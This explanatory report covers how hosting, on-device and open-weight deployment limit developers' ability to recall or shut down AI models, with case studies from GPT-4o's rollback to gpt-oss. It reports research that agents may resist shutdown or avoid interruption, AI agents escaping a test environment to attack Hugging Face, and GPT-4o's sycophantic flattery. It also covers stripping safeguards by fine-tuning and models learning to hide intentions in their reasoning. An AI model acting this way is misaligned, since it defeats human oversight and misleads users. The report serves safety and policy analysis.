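# Deployment choices that forfeit developers' ability to recall or shut down AI models

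## What it takes to recall or shut down a deployed model

A company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide where the model will run. Many developers keep it on servers that they or a cloud partner control and let customers use it over a network, an arrangement called a *hosted model*. A developer can also install a copy in a customer's own building, ship one inside every phone it sells, or publish the model for anyone to download. Developers usually choose based on cost, privacy and speed, but the choice also determines who can later correct the model or shut it down. A developer that hands over a copy may be unable to reverse that decision.

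The developer hands over a set of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, does a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. None of this requires the developer, so anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model for as long as the hardware lasts, and can pass on copies while keeping the original. Getting enough computing power isn't much of an obstacle for a determined organisation. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, frontier models are small enough that even a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster of machines. A model whose weights anyone may download is an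 *open-weight model*.

*Shutdown* means stopping running copies of a model, temporarily or permanently. *Replacement* means swapping a deployed model for a corrected or newer version. Customers would often prefer replacement, since a firm that has built its product on a model needs one to keep the product running. *Recall* means withdrawing a model version from use wherever it is running. A developer may be able to do one of these but not another. For example, it can publish a corrected version while the faulty one keeps running on thousands of machines.

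### What a hosting developer can do

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave the first systematic account of how a developer can respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed its structure from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Their toolkit has five groups of measures:

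- **User restrictions.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts access down to a list of approved customers.
- **Frequency limits.** It caps the number of prompts, function calls, end users or applications.
- **Capability limits.** It filters outputs, shortens the text that the model can take in at once, withdraws customers' ability to retrain the model, or restricts how far the model can act by itself.
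- **Use-case limits.** It bans high-stakes applications or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown.** It pulls the model from the market (earlier versions too, if they may share the fault), cuts the power to the machines that run it, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves.

Most of this stops well short of switching the model off. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour, and users discover that the looser limit makes autonomous agents practical. Some of those agents are then used in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services, and the model keeps running. Google made a similarly narrow correction in February 2024, when it paused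 Gemini's generation of images of people after a problem with the output. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode as a small precedent for emergency response.

All of these measures require the developer, or somebody acting with it, to control access to the model. O'Brien and his co-authors exclude open-source models such as BLOOM and Llama-2 from their framework, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that once somebody has downloaded a copy of a model, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, enforce rate limits, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue it. A developer can send a filter along with the weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially disable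 it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Day to day, losing the ability to monitor a model probably matters more than losing the ability to shut it down, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never learn that it has a reason to shut the model down. Discussions of control nevertheless focus mostly on shutdown.

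### Four conditions for a working recall

A recall works only if someone knows where the model's copies are, has the technical means and legal right to stop them, and is willing to do so.

To recall a model, a developer needs to know where its copies are. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record which organisations access a model and how, where it runs, and whether any outside party has full access to it. This is routine record-keeping for a hosted model, but it gets much harder once others receive the weights. If only a few recipients have them, the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but *The Closing Window* warns that it would be extremely difficult to verify that no recipient had made another copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists two of the methods researchers have developed for tracing a model's ancestry: inferring which base model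 a variant descends from, and watermarking the weights so that a copy stays recognisable after modification. Both help to identify a copy that an investigator already has or can query, but neither produces a list of the copies that exist.

To recall or shut down a deployed model, a developer needs a technical means of stopping it, such as shutting down the infrastructure it runs on, isolating it from the network, or revoking the credentials it uses to reach other systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists these as fallbacks for when ordinary shutdown fails, and adds that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. When the model runs on a customer's own hardware, only the customer can take these steps, unless the developer has built in its own way to stop the model.

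All of this is *system-level control*, meaning power over the hardware, software, keys and accounts around a model, which works whether or not the model cooperates. *Model-level corrigibility*, by contrast, is the model's own disposition to accept correction and shutdown. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) reviews the theoretical work on corrigibility and finds it discouraging. Elliott Thornley has proved that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions of rationality will often try to prevent, or sometimes cause, the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong have shown that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek out interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly. Perez infers that regulators should rely on outside layers of control that don't need the agent's cooperation.

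A system can be stopped even if it is not corrigible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences before it knew where the attack came from. The converse case is more relevant to deployment, because a perfectly obedient model on a network with no outside connection will never receive the developer's instruction to stop.

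Corrigibility may not survive a transfer of the weights either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The experiment concerned refusals of harmful requests, so it is an extrapolation to suppose that a trained willingness to be shut down could be removed as cheaply. But that willingness would also come from training, and whoever holds the weights can train them further.

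**A legal right to act.** A developer that cuts off a paying customer may breach its contract. O'Brien and his co-authors therefore want contracts to list deployment corrections as permitted actions, and to make exceptions to guaranteed uptime so that a developer does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. They would also require any partner that holds the weights to carry out the developer's decisions. Sometimes the law requires a developer to act. Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, which *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) quotes, obliges providers of high-risk systems that break the rules to bring them into conformity, withdraw them, disable them or recall them, "as appropriate", though it does not give providers the technical means to do so.

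Perez provides some evidence on how often legal authority and technical capacity are missing separately. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nothing stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, this was mostly because people who could have intervened had no clear legal or institutional authority to do so. For physical harms and systems acting autonomously, it was mostly because nobody had the technical capacity to intervene. The percentages are rough, since language models judged what could have happened and news reports rarely cover this, but the split between the two kinds of failure is plausible.

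**Willingness.** Pulling a model breaks the products that customers have built on it. Some customers will leave for a less careful competitor, and in medicine or infrastructure the interruption can itself do harm. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may see little point in withdrawing a model if open models will soon match it. Their two examples of quick withdrawal are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, taken down after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, taken down after three days. Almost nobody depended on either model yet. They worry that companies will hesitate longer as models are built into more products. That seems right, and it means that a developer can keep full technical control of a model and still become more reluctant to shut it down.

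### Who holds the switch

The developer is the obvious party to shut down a hosted model, but it often rents the machines the model runs on. Cloud companies run most large deployments, and they may also be able to take a model out of use altogether, depending on their contracts and technical permissions. Finer corrections, such as switching off one feature, are generally left to the developer. Cloud companies can also stop some copies of open-weight models by withdrawing the rented hardware that users run them on. When a customer runs a model on its own machines, the customer controls the shutdown and the developer has to ask for it.

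Governments can also shut down a model, usually by ordering whoever controls access to it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the order, which cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards, and argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Perez treats the dispute as one over who may decide to cut access and on what evidence, since nobody doubted that Anthropic could do it. Developers can lose that ability through their deployment choices. If customers abroad had held the weights,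 the same order to Anthropic would not have stopped their copies from running.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented reversal of a widely used model took less than a week. OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

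OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

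OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluation with the discovery, and say that it also found encouragement of self-harm. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the behaviour without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on the 29th that free users already had the old version and that paying users would have it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

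All four conditions held. OpenAI knew where the model was running, could change it there, was altering its own service, and had an acceptable earlier version to return to, so it lost little by reverting.

If customers had instead been running GPT-4o from their own copies of the weights, OpenAI would have had no usage data that weekend except what customers chose to send, and would have depended on complaints. It could have written the same corrective instructions on Sunday night, but each customer would have had to install them and could have removed them. Instead of rolling the model back, OpenAI could only have recommended that customers reload the previous file, if they had kept it. It could not have announced on 2 May that GPT-4o traffic was now using the earlier version, because it would have had no way to know. Casper and colleagues draw this contrast with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b,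 which the company cannot reverse as it reversed the April update. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers can publish corrected weights but cannot guarantee that users will adopt them.

The decision whether to withdraw the model would also have passed to the businesses using it. Early users had liked its flattery, so a business that saw its ratings rise might well have kept the model.

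However, the channel that let OpenAI repair the model for everyone in about a day had also let it spread the bad update to everyone in two days. Customers with their own copies would have received the update only if they had installed it, and cautious ones would have waited. A customer that fears a bad update more than a slow repair therefore has a legitimate reason to want the weights.

### Control by form of deployment

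Several common arrangements fall between hosting a model and publishing it. The table shows how far the developer can usually recall or shut down the model under each one, without special contract terms or technical locks.

| Form of deployment | Who can observe its use | Who can replace it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted:** runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls | Developer; cloud partner in part | Developer, for all users at once | Developer; often the cloud partner |
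| **Dedicated instance:** a copy reserved for one customer on a cloud provider's hardware | Customer; provider or developer as far as the contract allows | Provider or developer, often on a schedule that the customer accepts | Customer; provider; developer, usually through the provider |
| **On-premises:** runs on hardware in the customer's own facility | Customer; developer only if the system reports back | Customer, with files from the developer | Customer |
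| **Air-gapped:** runs on a network with no connection to the internet | Customer only | Customer, after someone carries the new files in | Customer only |
| **On-device:** sits on a phone, computer, vehicle or other end-user machine | User; device maker if the device sends data | Device maker, when the device connects and accepts updates | User; device maker, through an update |
| **Open-weight:** anyone may download the weights | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, if it chooses to | Each holder, for its own copy; a cloud company, for copies on its machines |

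## Open-weight models that their developers tried to withdraw

On at least three occasions, a developer has published a model's weights and then tried to withdraw them. Microsoft did this with the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and the speech model VibeVoice in September 2025. Runway, which makes AI tools for images and video, did it with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. Copies of all three models survived. Google's removal of Gemma from its AI Studio website in late 2025 differs from these cases because Google closed a hosted service and did not withdraw the weights.

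### WizardLM-2

A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. In an apology posted the next day and quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. According to an employee whose account Slashdot relayed from The Information, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests whether it can create violent or disturbing content, among other harms.

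404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again to the same two sites. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, declined to comment. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, put the largest version online as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. Microsoft had made this version by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. OctoAI kept the model available and within days was running the kind of test whose absence had led Microsoft to withdraw it. It published its findings in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

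### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been public since 2022. A Hugging Face user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, dated the removal to August 2024 in a warning to others who relied on the page. Runway's motive is uncertain. An IEEE Spectrum article reported that the removal came "seemingly in response to our questions" to companies about why they hosted image models whose training data may have included real pictures of child sexual abuse.

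By then the model had circulated for about two years. A community account, *SD v1.5*, put it back on Hugging Face, which listed 2.36 million downloads of that copy in November 2025. The figure covers roughly a month and includes automatic requests by software, so it greatly overstates the number of users. Still, it shows that the model was in heavy use more than a year after Runway removed it. Another user, ZXC172, keeps an archival copy and notes that the model is several generations out of date.

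The deletion mostly inconvenienced people who did not yet have a copy. Diffusers, a software library for running image models, looked up settings on Runway's page when it loaded certain files. Dhruv Nair wrote in a post that loading should still work for anyone who had saved the page's contents on their own machine. Everyone else could set the software to use a different copy.

### VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 as a research tool that turns text into recordings up to 90 minutes long, with as many as four speakers. On 5 September it posted a notice on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), saying that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the text-to-speech code. Microsoft did not describe these uses, though its list of risks on the same page includes fake audio for impersonation and fraud. In an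 earlier version of the notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was confident enough to reopen it, but the later version records only the removal.

Microsoft also withdrew only part of what it had published. It took down the larger version, which has 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), after about ten days. The weights of the smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, were still on Microsoft's Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, in August 2026. If the company wanted to stop people from faking voices, it made little sense to leave the smaller version up.

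According to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of the family's weights, somebody copied the larger version on 4 September, the day before the notice. The uploader of another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, took it from ModelScope, a Chinese site where Microsoft's files were also available. The uploader argues that the MIT License, which Microsoft chose, permits redistribution, and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. The argument looks sound, because the licence lets anyone copy and distribute the material and has no clause for withdrawing that permission.

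### Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Google published the weights of Gemma 3 in March 2025. AI Studio is a website where developers can try models on Google's servers. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had fabricated criminal allegations against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* quotes her letter to Google, in which she called the output "an act of defamation" and rejected the idea that it was a harmless error.

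Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio. It said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there, a use it had never intended, and that it wanted to prevent confusion. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reported that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API, which lets other software send requests to a hosted model. Three weeks later Blackburn sent a second letter complaining that Google had not responded meaningfully. Her office announced the letter in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

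VentureBeat treated the episode as a warning to developers that a model they depend on can disappear. The warning applied to people who used Gemma in AI Studio, but those who had downloaded the weights could still run the model, and their copies could still generate the same fabricated allegations.

### How the copies survive

Deleting the original page removes only one source of the model, and downloads are quick enough that a developer that notices its mistake within hours may already be too late. The files of the smaller VibeVoice model total 5.41 gigabytes and take about seven minutes to download on a 100-megabit home connection. The largest WizardLM-2 model is roughly 280 gigabytes in its original form, which takes less than an hour to download over a gigabit line and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

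Some recipients then put their copies back online, often to keep their own software working and sometimes as a matter of principle. The Hugging Face account *backups* stores copies of other developers' open models, including a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and its profile includes a request that the site not delete the account. Reposting models is easier when users have advance warning. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Its users coordinated on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

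Other people convert the model into more convenient forms. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the files and lets cheaper hardware run the model, usually with a small loss of quality. One compressed version of the withdrawn VibeVoice model, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, needs up to about 13.3 gigabytes of graphics memory. On a high-end gaming card it produced 52 seconds of speech in around nine seconds. Eric Bezzam adapted the same model to work with Transformers, a standard software library for running AI models. The model has therefore become easier to use since Microsoft withdrew it. The simplest way to find copies, comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the original's, also fails on converted versions, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint.

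Unlike conversion, further training, or *fine-tuning*, produces a new model that behaves differently. It can cheaply stop a model from refusing harmful requests, as Lermen's experiment with Llama 2-Chat showed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They expect that enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work more laborious.

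As the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Most misusers therefore don't need the skill to do this themselves. Users may also weaken safeguards by accident when fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. By the time a developer decides to withdraw a model, the most dangerous version may be one that someone else made.

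Without usage data, the developer also can't tell how much any of this matters. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. But download counts don't measure use, since a downloaded copy may never be run and a single download can supply a whole company. The uploader of *vibevoice-models* says VibeVoice's weights have several built-in safeguards, including logging of user requests. Logging, at least, can't be built into the weights, because it requires separate software that the user can leave out.

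The *Framework* suggests that developers watch for problems indirectly, by looking for abuse of similar hosted models, tracking derivatives on public sites, and sharing warnings with other companies. These methods might reveal a new kind of misuse, but Microsoft could not use them to find out how many copies of VibeVoice are running or whether its withdrawal reduced the number.

### Why a corrected version does not displace the old one

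A developer that cannot remove a faulty model can publish a better one in the hope of making it obsolete, but many users have reasons to keep the old one.

If a clinic has fine-tuned an open model to write medical notes, a correction to the original model does not reach the clinic's version, which is built on the old weights. To benefit, the clinic would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model, test the result and replace every copy in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies which build open models into their products inherit the models' flaws, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Casper and colleagues describe open models passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in different countries. Firms at each stage would have to adopt a fix before it reached the final user, and any of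 them could decide that the work wasn't worth it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is good evidence of how long an old model can stay in use. Much newer image models had been available for years when its replacement page recorded those 2.36 million downloads. Many of the users were presumably keeping old projects running, but the download figure doesn't distinguish them from people who wanted the model because of what it might have learned from illegal images.

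People who want the faulty behaviour have the strongest reason to keep the old version. In December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller speech model. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft supplied the voices in a fixed format and asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team. Someone who wants to impersonate a particular person gains nothing by switching to this model. Honest users may not want to switch either, because the new model produces about ten minutes of speech, while the old one could produce 90.

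This makes the period before publication much more valuable, because a developer can still change its mind then. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A developer can also release a model in stages, as the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the *Framework*, did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until that last step, it could have withdrawn the model as easily as any hosted one. Staging does not protect against flaws discovered only after the weights are published.

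### What a legal order could reach

As far as is publicly known, no court or regulator ordered any of these removals, but a regulator in the European Union now could. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". High-risk systems are dealt with separately, in Article 20. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

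The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the Commission would presumably read the terms in much the same way for models. Withdrawal means preventing further supply. The developer of an open-weight model could end its own supply by deleting its pages, as Runway did. Recall means getting the product back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the developer could do little to achieve any of these. But the definition refers to measures that aim at these results, so a public appeal to stop using the model might meet the developer's legal obligation even if every copy kept running.

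The order would also bind only the provider that received it. According to the *Framework*, the EU's code of practice treats a company that modifies a model as a provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could then send that company a separate request, if it could identify the company and had some way to make it comply. Somebody who uploads an unchanged copy seems to fall outside the definition of a provider, which covers those who develop a model or have one developed for them.

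In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and shutting down only those copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because he thought it wrong to regulate models by their size and cost.

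Because the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, a developer could have published a model's weights and still complied by being able to switch off its own servers. If the duty had covered every copy, no developer of a covered model could have legally published the weights, since it could never have promised to stop copies held by others. The limit therefore left out the copies that are hardest to stop. The bill dealt with those mainly before release, by forbidding developers to make a model available if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain big customers used to train or run models.

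This last provision anticipated the usual argument for why open weights can be recalled, which is that governments can go to the companies that store and run the copies. Hosting sites can remove models. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that, in an earlier rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI, Hugging Face staff flagged Runway's Stable Diffusion page and reserved the right to disable it while waiting for a formal legal request. Bengio and colleagues consider removal by the main sites a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. Removal could therefore help considerably when a model's main danger is misuse by large numbers of unskilled people.

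The barrier is much lower for anyone prepared to search. The Civitai models reappeared on another site, and one of the VibeVoice copies came from ModelScope, which a European or American order might not bind. Hosts also have to recognise each copy, including compressed and fine-tuned versions under new names, and the *Framework* warns that use restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives. Hosts can be inconsistent when they decide for themselves what to remove. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had deleted models that imitated Xi's singing but kept equivalent ones of Joe Biden. A precise legal order would help with that, but somebody would still have to keep finding the copies.

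An order to cloud companies could stop models that are already running, which removal from a download site cannot do. It would work best against a company like OctoAI, which chose the model and knew what it was serving under the altered name. When a customer rents bare machines and loads its own files, the cloud company may not know which model is running unless it inspects the customer's workload.

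The effect of such an order therefore depends heavily on the model's size. VibeVoice runs on a gaming graphics card at home, without a cloud company. The largest open models need far more hardware, which most people can only rent, so cutting off rented access would stop most of their users. The remaining users would be organisations with enough machines of their own, which are also the ones best able to retrain the model for harmful purposes.

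## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the reasons for open-weight release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Microsoft and Runway had tried to withdraw models after publishing them, but OpenAI assumed that it could never get these back and did its checking beforehand. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that the company would then have no way to add safeguards or "to revoke access". The larger model runs on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, as much as many laptops have, so an order to cloud companies would do little to stop people from running it.

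### Why OpenAI published the models

Chief executive Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was on the "wrong side of history" over open models. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) presented the release as a way to change that while keeping the company's most valuable intellectual property private. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as wanting to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*, he also spoke of building a "democratic" AI infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) emphasised low cost and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the model card, OpenAI said that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost often rule out a hosted service.

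As a precaution, OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the training data, especially on biological weapons, and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. It avoided training the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because earlier research had suggested that such training teaches a model to hide bad intentions. This gives anyone who runs gpt-oss a better chance of spotting misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing.

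### The worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

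They removed the model's refusals by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while reasoning. The training data included public question sets, internal data developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory protocols containing errors that OpenAI's hosted model o3 had inserted for the model in training to find.

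The researchers tested whether all this would bring the model to "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, but in July 2025 it had treated a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

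| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
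| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly ahead |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. Most of the table supports this, but the TroubleshootingBench result does not. That result deserves extra weight because scientists wrote the benchmark's questions from their own laboratory work and the protocols were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them. Some of gpt-oss's lead may come from web browsing, which the other open models did not have. The researchers also did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated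 what an attacker could already do with them.

The conclusion also depended on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance a month or two earlier. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI then cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but this precaution seems to have achieved little. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Bengio and colleagues report much better results from filtering elsewhere, so OpenAI may have removed too little.

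For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which usually require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover hidden text. The training barely helped, and the model stayed below o3 on every test. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks where an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence, and no model succeeded in any of them without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones.

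### The 1.2-point gap to o3

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a multiple-choice test of practical biological know-how. OpenAI's publications differ on which model scored higher. Wallace and colleagues write that the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, but their bar chart shows o3 ahead, as does the model card, which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss. Zhang's figure seems to come from the chart and to describe the fine-tuned model, which OpenAI never released, though Zhang does not mention this.

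Either way, the gap is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues caution that the margin of error on some of their tests is several points, and o3 beat the fine-tuned model on their other three biology tests. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI systems have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

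OpenAI could describe the same results on this test as better or worse than expert, depending on how it set the expert score. Every model in the model card beat 63 per cent, the score of a strong individual expert (the 80th percentile). None beat 80 per cent, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its methods. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Among other changes, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and created TroubleshootingBench. It rejected a proposal to stop using ProtocolQA in its risk thresholds, saying that no other test gave the same information.

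METR (2025) acknowledges that its role was narrow. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what an attacker might achieve with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

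The most serious limit was that METR never learned what would have counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR had pressed OpenAI on this because o3 already exceeded expert scores on all but ProtocolQA of the four biology evaluations then in use, so the classification could depend heavily on a single test. Outsiders could check how OpenAI had trained and evaluated gpt-oss, but they had to trust OpenAI's judgment that the results were too low to count as High.

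### Can testing replace recall?

The case for relying on tests is reasonable. If OpenAI's researchers, who have better methods than almost any attacker, cannot make a model dangerous, the company is unlikely to need a recall for that particular danger. The study was much more demanding than the usual check of whether the released version refuses bad requests. Özcan and colleagues write that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. OpenAI had already assumed this would happen and had tested such a version.

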